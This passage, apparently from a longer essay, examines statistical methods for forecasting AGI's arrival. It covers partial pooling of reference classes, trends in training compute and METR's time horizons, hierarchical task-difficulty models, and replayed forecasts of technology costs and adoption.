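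The next influence on the forecast is the choice of classes. Pooling limits the influence of each of Davidson's classes, but adding one slow class, ancient ambitions, with the same invented rate of 1 in 3,000 as before, still lowers the forecast from 5.2% to 3.7%. That is almost exactly what the class of ambitious technologies gives alone. Leaving out the two upper limits instead lowers the forecast from 5.2% to 4.1%, and entering them as limits would lower it further, because an upper limit is evidence only against high rates. Treating them as estimates therefore matters more than the choice between a half-normal and a half-Cauchy, although it seemed harmless at the start.

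Forecasts that use a single reference class are sensitive to much the same things. Davidson's tables show how his forecast for 2036, made from the end of 2020, varies with each input.

| Setting | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 | First-trial probability 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One virtual success, starting in 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Ten virtual successes | 14% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
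| Half a virtual success | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| A tenth of a virtual success | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.93% |
| Starting in 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Starting in 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The forecast changes by a factor of six across the first row. It changes much less down the middle column, unless the forecaster chooses a tenth of a virtual success or counts every year since 1650 equally, and Davidson gives good reasons to do neither. In the last column the choice of row hardly matters, because someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 expected decades of failure and learns little from them. Over the full range of starting probabilities that Davidson thought anyone could easily justify, from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50, the forecast goes from about 0.5% to 12%.

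Pooling therefore removes disagreement over which class to favour, but a larger source of disagreement remains. Two people who accept the same four rates but favour different classes could arrive at 3.6% and 7.1%, and pooling would bring both to between 5% and 6% under any of the priors considered here. Two people who disagree about the rates, or about whether immortality belongs on the list, would stay about as far apart as before. Even the highest figure in either table is far below the late-2026 forecasts that use measured AI progress, so no choice of prior on τ could reconcile the two approaches.

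## Pooling compute and capability trends

The calculation of AGI's annual rate used four uncertain inputs and a run of failures. Training compute and AI capabilities have far better records, with dozens of dated measurements. A hierarchical model can therefore rely much more on data and less on its priors, although it still can't estimate everything a forecaster needs.

### Growth in training compute

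Epoch AI's estimate that compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 covers leading language models. A trend fitted to all notable AI models, to the few largest at each date or to one company's models could have a different rate. This is a mild form of the reference class problem, but small differences in growth rate compound. After four years, compute is 256 times as high with fourfold annual growth and 625 times as high with fivefold growth, which is 2.4 times as much. The gap in dates is more modest, because the slower trend reaches 625 times the starting level only about eight months after the faster one.

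Treating each of these groups as a class and shrinking its growth rate towards the common mean would count some models more than once, because the groups overlap. A large OpenAI language model would count four times, as a notable model, a frontier model, a large language model and an OpenAI model. The pooled rate would then look more precise than it is, as the average overrun did when the same dams appeared under several names.

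Companies are a better unit, because most models have a single developer. If C_ij is the compute for company j's i-th model and t_ij is its release date in years, the model is:

ln C_ij = a_j + b_j t_ij + e_ij

b_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Each company has its own starting level a_j and slope b_j, so its compute grows by a factor of e^(b_j) a year, and e_ij is the scatter around that trend. The next table shows three invented companies, with τ set at 0.2, so a company's growth factor typically differs from the common one by about 20%.

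| Company | Growth a year from its own models | Standard error of b_j | Growth a year after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0-fold | 0.10 | 4.1-fold |
| B | 5.0-fold | 0.15 | 4.9-fold |
| C | 7.0-fold | 0.40 | 5.1-fold |

Company C has released few models, so one unusually large training run could explain its high growth rate. Partial pooling therefore moves its estimate most of the way to the common rate of 4.7, which cuts its projected four-year growth from 2,400-fold to about 660-fold.

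### Whether the trend continues

A compute forecast can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged the growth rate, or because the rate later changed. If the standard error of the common slope is 0.1, compute four years ahead is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. If growth falls from fivefold to twofold a year after two years, compute rises 100-fold over the four years rather than 625-fold, and the forecast is too high by a factor of about six.

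Growth rates can change, as when annual growth in the computing power of AI chips sold fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold after 2023. Over three years, that is the difference between a 216-fold increase and one of about 16-fold.

Data from more AI companies wouldn't have helped much in estimating how much the whole industry's growth changes over time. The companies buy chips from the same few suppliers and compete for the same investors and electricity, so a shortage would slow them all in the same year. Observing ten companies for ten years therefore provides something closer to ten years of evidence than to a hundred. The spread τ in the company model measures only how much growth differs between companies. Estimating changes in the industry's growth requires trends that have had time to break, and most of those are in other technologies.

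### What a time horizon measures

For capabilities, the best-known trend is METR's time horizon. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to each AI's successes and failures on a set of tasks, mostly in software:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person (its human time), h is the AI's time horizon, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. On this curve, the AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β).

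A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on any one task may be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third and had mixed results on the rest.

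The measurements have become less precise as AI has improved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came with a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

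Doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold for the older seven-month doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already put recent growth at about tenfold a year, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The November figure does not show that slowdown yet.

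Choosing between the two rates has already mattered. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast slightly in case growth had sped up. A working week is about 40 hours, so the result is near the top of that range, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

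### Moss's hierarchical model

METR estimates each AI's horizon separately, then draws a trend line through the horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, combined the two steps in one hierarchical model, using a method from educational testing called *item response theory*. An exam score depends on which questions happen to be on the paper, so this method estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In Moss's version the students are AIs and the questions are METR's tasks. In simplified notation:

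P(AI i solves task j) = σ(a_j(θ_i − d_j))

d_j = c + k ln t_j + u_j, where u_j ~ Normal(0, σ_d²)

θ_i = g(release date of i) + v_i, where v_i ~ Normal(0, σ_θ²)

θ_i is the AI's ability, d_j is the task's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Difficulty rises with human time, but u_j lets two tasks of the same length differ. Similarly, ability follows a growth curve g, but v_i lets two AIs released on the same day differ.

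Task difficulty and AI ability are both partially pooled. If the results for a task give little information about its difficulty, the estimate stays close to the usual difficulty for its length, much as Efron's kidney scores moved towards the usual score for a person's age. If an AI does surprisingly well on a few tasks, its estimated ability moves back towards the trend. Exchangeability is also much easier to justify for these tasks than for AGI, because someone who knows only that two tasks each take an hour has no reason to expect one of them to be harder.

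Tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long, so an unusually hard ten-minute task can be as hard as a typical 47-minute one. METR's curve has no separate term for this variation.

### Four curves and one set of data

Moss tried four shapes for g. With the linear curve, ability rises steadily and the time horizon grows exponentially. With the quadratic curve, growth accelerates. The power-law curve can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve approaches a ceiling.

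All four curves fit about equally well. Their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the result, were all about 0.067, while always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Their scores on a more sensitive measure, which tests predictions of left-out data, differed by at most about six points. Moss concluded that the data couldn't distinguish between the curves, but their forecasts differ.

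| Curve | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never reached | Almost never reached | – |

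Moss took the 125-year horizon from the AI Futures Project's work on the Automated Coder. Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings. This takes a little under four years on the linear curve, with Moss's estimate of 4.3 months per doubling, and about two years on the quadratic curve. The choice of curve therefore matters more for the longer horizon. The linear and quadratic dates are ten months apart for a one-month horizon and more than two and a half years apart for 125 years.

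The probability that AI will reach a 125-year horizon before June 2031 is about 2.5% under the linear curve and something like 90% under the quadratic curve, judging by the quadratic's mean and interval. The combined forecast is therefore almost the same as the weight given to the quadratic curve. It is about 20% if that weight is 20%, and about 46% if the two curves are weighted equally.

Each interval in the table assumes that its curve is right, so none of them includes uncertainty about which curve is right. Better estimates of the tasks and AIs would narrow the intervals but leave the gap between the curves, at least until new models come out. Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a certain date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior, so the data provided almost no information about it.

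METR defends the exponential trend on its website because it fits the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR considers an S-shaped curve a poor choice because growth hasn't slowed and small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to trust any particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling. The comparison also covers little of the faster growth since 2024 and leaves out gently accelerating curves like Moss's quadratic.

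### METR's replies and the break in 2024

A METR researcher replied to Moss that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss's main analysis had used a newer dataset that starts later. When Moss refitted all four curves to the combined data, they still performed about equally well, differing by at most three points on the more sensitive measure. But the data had a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that none of the smooth curves fit well.

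The two straight lines that Epoch AI preferred would handle it better, but Moss didn't try them because the models took so long to run. If the second line continues, the forecast looks like Moss's linear one with a slightly different slope. But a forecaster who has just seen one break in the trend should allow for another, which could speed progress up or slow it down. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent progress may be an early sign of another break, but it is imprecise. Lifland and colleagues report that METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

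A hierarchical model could treat each period's growth rate, including the next period's, as a draw from a common distribution. This would require estimates of how much growth rates vary between periods and how often a new period begins. The time-horizon record contains two periods and one break. With only two periods, the prior on the spread of growth rates largely determines the result, just as it would with two reference classes.

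The other dispute concerned the horizon at 80% success. Moss distinguished a *typical* task, of average difficulty for its length, from a task picked at random. The two give the same horizon at 50% success, but at 80% the horizon for random tasks is much shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's figures were 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random ones, whereas METR had reported about 15 minutes.

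Moss said that METR was measuring success on typical tasks and so overstating what AI can reliably do by about a factor of ten. METR's researcher replied that its curve is fitted to every task of a given length, including hard ones, so it comes closer to the random-task definition. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong. A statistician who works with METR then reported a separate Bayesian model that also used random tasks but gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

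The statistician's likely explanation is that METR measured some human times and only guessed others. Moss's single spread σ_d covers both groups, so errors in the guesses look like real differences in difficulty. About 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. The way tasks are grouped can therefore make two careful hierarchical models of much the same data disagree by a factor of ten or more. The effect on dates is smaller. Using random tasks instead of typical ones delays the 125-year horizon at 80% success by 20 months under the linear curve and by 10 months under the quadratic.

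### How well the present is known

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its results depend on its choices. The note focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then the strongest model METR had measured and therefore the one whose results were most sensitive to those choices.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Reasonable alternative success curves | Up to 35% shorter |
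| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 12 hours falls to about 7 |
| Treating all tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10–15% shorter |
| Allowing for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% shorter, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

METR thought the choice of tasks added more uncertainty than any choice about the curve, often a factor of two in either direction.

Perversely, an AI could get a longer 50% horizon by failing at trivial tasks. In one check, METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures make it shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

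A bit of pooling largely fixes this. METR tried pulling each AI's slope β towards the average slope, and its predictions for unseen groups of tasks kept improving as the pull got stronger. The best version gave every AI the same slope, which is complete pooling. As with the baseball players, the AIs were similar enough that treating them as identical lost nothing.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is much more secure than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertain human times and for people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler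 couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks are longer than they seem, and horizons have grown faster than the trend line shows.

### A newer model of task difficulty

The most thorough hierarchical analysis so far is Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Like Moss, they gave each task its own difficulty. They also added an effect for each of the 79 families of similar tasks, and let difficulty vary with the logarithm of human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

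They also accounted for the similarity between repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, an AI would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%, so the eighth attempt at a task adds much less information than the first. Treating the attempts as independent is another case of counting the same evidence twice.

Nguyen and Fithian trained their model on four-fifths of the task families, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every family. Their model beat METR's shared-slope version on all twelve of their scores. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both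 are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian didn't use release dates in their fit and don't dispute the exponential growth, but their analysis still matters for forecasts. A time horizon depends on how ability rises over time and on how difficulty rises with task length. The METR tasks in their dataset stop at about 30 hours, so nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. If each doubling of length adds half as much difficulty beyond 30 hours as it does below, the same steady rise in ability would double the horizon every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6. If it adds twice as much, the horizon would double every 7.2 months. Forecasters who disagree about whether progress will accelerate may partly be disagreeing about how hard very long tasks are.

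### Different kinds of work

The figures so far mostly cover software tasks whose answers a computer can check. One of the researchers who developed the measure at METR warns that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics are about the same as for software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter.

Real research may also be harder than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Faisal gives the companies' horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The comparison is indirect, because Naam estimated the METR values from scores on other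 benchmarks. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or about a year and a half. Naam thinks the gap is growing. If so, the two trends also have different slopes, and the software trend is weaker evidence of when AI could do everything else.

Partial pooling suits this problem well because each kind of work could have its own level and slope, while the estimates for kinds with few measurements could draw on data from the others. Benchmarks already provide some of the data. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory to combine many of them into one score, but doesn't convert that score to human time. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on 164. On software alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A model with one general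 ability for each AI and a smaller adjustment for each subject could represent both Astra's overall lead and Fable's lead on software.

Partial pooling would be weakest for tasks that depend on judgement, which is where it matters most for AGI. According to Faisal, METR has only a few of these tasks, such as designing an evaluation that METR itself would want to use, and no AI's design has yet been good enough. With so little data, the pooled slope for judgement would come almost entirely from software and mathematics, but people disagree about whether judgement improves at a similar pace.

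### Where a prior on the curve could come from

The data don't determine the curve's shape, so the forecaster needs another basis for choosing it. One candidate is the AI Futures Project's argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite, but even if that is right, the curve could bend before the horizon reaches one month or long after.

The alternative is to look at what happened to other long exponential trends. A hierarchical model could give each technology its own growth rate and curvature, and estimate how often such trends steepen, continue or flatten. AI's curvature would be one more draw from that distribution. This would use far more history than METR's seven years of models, but it requires treating AI as exchangeable with technologies such as solar panels. Anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research has reason to object, because better solar panels do little to help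 people invent the next ones.

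## What tests of past forecasts show

Many technologies have decades of recorded costs and sales, so researchers can check how well old trends predicted later ones. They make a forecast using only the data available in, say, 1975, and compare it with what happened. In a similar test in the baseball study, pooling cut errors by about 70%, but baseball players are far more alike than technologies are. The tests on technologies are more relevant to AI, although most pool only part of the forecast.

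### Replayed forecasts of costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well six formulas would have forecast the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data on each. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

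Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Nagy and colleagues estimated each technology's trend from its own data alone, but used partial pooling to estimate the size of the errors. In their model, each technology has its own starting level of error and its own rate of error growth, both drawn from a common distribution. The margin of error for a technology with a short record therefore depends partly on the other 61 technologies, but its central forecast does not.

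Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes in cost. If y is the logarithm of the cost, their basic model for technology j is:

y_t = y_(t−1) + d_j + random shock

Here d_j is the average yearly change. Each technology has its own d_j and its own volatility K_j, the standard deviation of the shocks. If the shocks in different years are independent, a forecast h years ahead from m yearly changes has an expected squared error of:

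K_j² (h + h²/m)

The h term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The h²/m term comes from misjudging d_j, an error the forecaster repeats in every future year.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the difference by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next year. Most of their records were too short to show how much carried over for a particular technology, so they used a single value, 0.63, for all of them. With that value, the model predicted the size of the errors well at almost every horizon. They had chosen 0.63 to match the errors, so the agreement is partly a result of fitting, though a single value could easily have failed to fit all twenty horizons.

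This method is close to partial pooling, but it estimates the average change and the volatility separately for each technology (no pooling) and uses a single carry-over value for all of them (complete pooling). A full hierarchical model would partially pool the 53 values of d_j. Farmer and Lafond say that the other technologies don't affect their central forecast for any one technology, but are used to test whether its error range is believable. For example, they gave a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, and the reason to trust that figure was how well the method had done on other technologies.

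### How much pooling the trends might add

Farmer and Lafond's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a hierarchical model would reduce forecast errors. Most of their technologies are chemicals, whose costs fell by about 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between chemicals. A rate estimated from five yearly changes typically has a standard error of about 3 points too, so partial pooling would move each chemical's rate roughly halfway to the average. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the expression in brackets is 20 + 400/5 = 100, and 80 of that comes from the estimated rate. Pooling would halve that part, reducing the total to 60. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the total, so it would fall by a little over a fifth.

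That gain depends on pooling chemicals with other chemicals. If all 53 technologies share one distribution, the standard deviation between them rises to about 15 points (on the logarithmic scale). The estimate for a typical chemical then gives about 96% of the weight to its own rate, so pooling improves it very little. Pooling makes the forecast much worse for transistors, whose cost fell by 39% a year. Even if their five-year record showed exactly that rate, pooling would reduce the estimated fall to 31% a year, and the predicted cost after 20 years would be 13 times too high.

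This is the Clemente problem again. Someone forecasting the cost of a plastic can avoid it by pooling only with other chemicals, but AGI has no such obvious group.

### Technologies missing from the tests

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. They made this selection using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. The remaining technologies kept improving, which makes trends look more dependable than they would have seemed in advance.

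Even so, the results help somewhat in judging whether AI's trends will continue. The records include several breaks in trend, but these weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts also improved as Farmer and Lafond used more years of data, up to the 16 they tried in their main analysis, which suggests that old data stayed relevant. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

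This supports extrapolating something like METR's time horizons with a wide margin of error. It is much weaker evidence about the annual rate for AGI, because all 53 technologies already existed when their cost records began. This list of technologies with falling prices therefore leaves out everything that people tried and failed to invent.

### Whether to count years or effort

Wright's law resembles Davidson's idea of counting research effort or compute instead of years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested it on 51 technologies, using the amounts that manufacturers actually went on to produce, which nobody could have known at the time of the forecast. Even with this unfair advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than a plain trend over time.

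Production usually grew at a steady rate, so rules based on production and rules based on time gave similar forecasts. If production doubles every five years, for example, "cost falls 20% per doubling" and "cost falls 20% every five years" give the same forecast. The two rules differ only when growth speeds up or slows down, and the data contain few clear examples of this. So these tests can't show whether Davidson should have counted years or effort. The choice could matter a lot if growth in AI compute changes sharply.

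Lafond and colleagues also warn that their sample is probably strongly biased, because it consists of examples that earlier researchers chose to publish. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond 2025) reviews a decade of work on such models at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford.

### Adoption curves with a shared prior

The closest thing to a large test of partial pooling on technologies is a chapter of a 2026 doctoral thesis. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, collected 120 records of how technologies spread, some of them centuries old. He fitted each with an S-shaped curve:

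Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−βk(t − t₀)))^(1/β)

Y is the level of use, L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ sets the timing. β controls how lopsided the curve is, and Wagenvoort sets it to 2/3 for every technology. Each technology has its own L, k and t₀, but the priors for k and the volatility reflect the growth rates of the whole collection.

Wagenvoort then tested the forecasts on past data. For 68 technologies, he had enough data to make a forecast when the technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level. These forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual outcome, sometimes many decades ahead. The stated ranges were mostly about right, but the original model was somewhat overconfident about how high use could go, so he widened its forecasts.

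That is an impressive result for such early forecasts, but it doesn't show how much pooling contributed. The main comparison is between three curve shapes, all with Bayesian priors. A fairer test of pooling would keep the curve the same and vary only how much each technology's forecast draws on the others. Wagenvoort also used the full dataset to choose β and to check the priors and the widening, so the replayed forecasts relied partly on data that wouldn't have been available at the time. He included only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their ceiling. A forecaster looking at a technology at 5% of its ceiling doesn't know that it will reach 80%, or even that it is at 5%.

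Wagenvoort estimates that solar power has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level, so its ceiling could be anywhere from 7 to more than 300 times current use. Its growth is still almost exponential, and forecasters can't tell from 120 other technologies where it will stop. They have the same difficulty with METR's time horizons, whose record is much shorter.

The thesis gives a 90% range of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours for solar power's yearly output in 2050. A working paper based on the same chapter, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), gives 18 to 290. The median rose only from about 80 to about 85, but the top of the range fell by more than a third. Wagenvoort and colleagues present their method as suitable for any technology that follows an S-curve, and mention AI as one reason such forecasts matter. The method could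 help predict how quickly AGI would spread once it existed, but not when it would arrive, because the curve starts only when people have something to adopt.

### New products with no sales record

Companies often have to forecast a product's sales before anyone has bought it, which is more like AGI's position. Many use the Bass model, which Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*. If F is the share of eventual buyers who already own the product, ownership grows at the rate:

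dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

Here p measures how readily people buy without influence from others, and q measures how strongly existing owners influence them. A forecaster with no sales data can borrow p and q from a similar older product. This is a single-class forecast whose class has one member. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) lists two of the familiar problems with this approach, drawing on work by Paul Goodwin and others: there are no clear criteria for choosing the older product, and failed products are often missing from the data.

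In 1990, Peter Lenk and Ambar Rao proposed using a hierarchical model instead, in which many earlier products supply the prior for a new product's p and q, and the forecaster updates it as sales come in. *Predicting future insurance markets* (Maier and Scherer, 2026) does something similar for privately owned electric cars in Germany. In its prior, the log-odds of p have a variance of about 1.5, so p typically differs from its median by a factor of about 3.4. The corresponding standard deviation is about 1.2, a little more than the τ of 1 in the pooled forecast for AGI. Consumer products may therefore differ from one another about as much as whole reference classes were assumed to in the AGI forecast, though some of this spread is probably error in the older estimates.

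Maier and Scherer also tried a prior from a smaller set of estimates specific to electric cars. The two priors gave different forecasts at first, but nearly the same ones after updating on quarterly data from July 2020 to January 2026. The paper demonstrates the method without scoring its forecasts against later sales. Still, it shows why the choice of earlier products can make little difference in marketing, where sales soon provide strong evidence about the new product. Another year without AGI doesn't provide such strong evidence about AGI.

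Vartanova and colleagues surveyed Americans about 65 consumer products in 2022 and again in 2025. For each product, they predicted how many people owned it using data on the other 64, then scored the predictions. Their model uses a product's age, ratings of how useful, enjoyable and easy to use it is, and how much other people encourage its use. The model resembles a regression on the features of past projects and doesn't require assigning each product to one class.

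| Basis for the prediction | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average ownership of the other products | 15.1 |
| Years since launch | 14.4 |
| Years since launch and people's ratings | 12.0 |
| Years since launch and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| Years since launch and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

Information about what a product is like clearly improved the forecasts. People's ratings improved them less than the AI models' ratings did, but that smaller improvement is safer to rely on, because the models rated the products in 2026, when their training data already covered which ones had become popular. Vartanova and colleagues compared older and newer versions of each model and found no sign that this had affected the ratings. But they couldn't check this for the original 65 products, because even the older versions' training data covered how those had fared.

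The ratings also failed to improve predictions of change. Between 2022 and 2025, forecasts based on each product's earlier ownership and age were off by an average of 2.6 points, and adding any of the three sets of ratings left the average error at about 2.6. Three years is a short period, and ownership of most products barely changed, so this is weak evidence that ratings can't predict growth. Still, the study's success was in explaining differences between existing products, which is easier than predicting when something will happen.

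Ratings from the two AI models gave almost equally accurate results on the 65 old products, but they led to predictions that differ by a factor of three for a new product, a home machine that compacts soft plastic. The predicted share of people who will own one in 2027 is 0.9% with one set of ratings and 2.7% with the other. Methods with equally good records can therefore disagree widely on a case unlike those in the test. This may be a bigger problem for AGI, which resembles past technologies much less than a plastic compactor resembles other household gadgets.

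### What averaging can and can't do

The evidence is better for the simpler practice of averaging several forecasts. J. Scott Armstrong's *Combining Forecasts* (2001) reviewed 30 comparisons and found that equally weighted averages had about 12.5% less error than the typical forecast they included, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%.

Part of the benefit of averaging forecasts is arithmetic. The absolute error of an average can't be greater than the average of the absolute errors, and it is smaller whenever some forecasts are too high and others too low. If the truth is 10 and two forecasts are 8 and 14, their errors average 3, but the forecasts average 11, which is off by only 1. If the forecasts are 4 and 6, their errors average 5, and their average is also off by 5, so averaging only keeps the forecaster from relying on the worse forecast.

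Davidson's four classes have annual rates between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100. If AGI's true rate is within that range, the average of the four is more accurate than a typical class. If the true rate is outside it, as most late-2026 forecasts imply, all four rates are wrong in the same direction and their average is no more accurate than a typical class.

Armstrong's result also gives no reason to prefer a hierarchical model to a plain average. In the AGI calculation, the pooled forecast was centred on a plain average of the log rates. Partial pooling added only a measure of the uncertainty around that average, which a comparison of average errors doesn't test.

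### A test on the technologies of 1920

Davidson suggested checking his method on developments that people around 1920 expected to be important, but nobody appears to have done this. There also seems to be no published test of whether pooling reference classes improves forecasts of AI milestones. The case for using partial pooling on AGI therefore rests on theory and on tests on subjects that differ from AGI in important ways.

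Researchers could run Davidson's test with three teams. The first would go through books and magazines published before 1920 and list every predicted development specific enough for its arrival to be dated, including those that never arrived. The second would find out when each one arrived, if it did. The third would sort the list into classes and estimate a rate for each class from cases that ended before 1920. The third team should work from descriptions that hide the outcomes, but its members would still know some of them, such as the arrival of television. AI models would have the same problem unless they were trained only on text from before 1920.

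Researchers could then test several methods on the same list. They should include a single class chosen by a fixed rule, the plain average of all the classes, complete pooling, and a hierarchical model with a prior on τ fixed in advance. They could also include any forecast from 1920 whose author reasoned from causes and gave a date. With each method, they would estimate the chance that a development arrives by 1930, 1945 and 1970. In 1930 they would update the estimates to account for whatever hadn't arrived yet, as forecasters do with AGI.

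The researchers should also test each method by leaving out whole classes in turn and forecasting developments in the missing one. AGI doesn't clearly belong to any class, so the test would be too easy if the methods could learn from other members of the same class. If partial pooling works as its supporters expect, it should do better than a single class on this harder test.

The researchers could score each method by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened in each case, then averaging over the list. This penalises a method heavily for treating something as almost impossible when it then happens. They should also check calibration, for example whether about a tenth of the developments given a 10% chance arrived on time. A hierarchical model that scored about the same as the plain average but was better calibrated would still be worth using, because its main claimed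 advantage is that it represents uncertainty properly.

Finding enough cases would be the hardest part of a test. The pooled forecast gives AGI a 5.2% chance of arriving within ten years, and the lowest single-class forecast gives it 3.6%. Suppose two methods assigned these chances to every development. If 5.2% were correct, researchers would need about 2,750 independent cases before they could expect the better method to lead by two standard errors. Longer forecasts would require far fewer cases. Annual rates of 1 in 170 and 1 in 300 imply chances of 26% and 15% over fifty years, and about 220 cases would be enough to distinguish them.

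Researchers could probably compile a list of 220 developments, but the developments wouldn't be independent. A war or a depression can speed up or delay many technologies at once, and forecasts for 1930 and 1945 often concern the same development. Farmer and Lafond had a similar problem, since their 6,391 forecasts overlapped and came from only 53 technologies. They simulated thousands of artificial histories from their model to see how large the errors could be by chance. Researchers could do the same here, with shocks that affect several technologies in the same year.

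A test on past AI milestones, such as beating the best human players at chess and Go, would be more relevant but provide even less information. A single advance in methods or hardware often brings several milestones within a few years. If 30 milestones had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they would provide about as much information as two independent ones.
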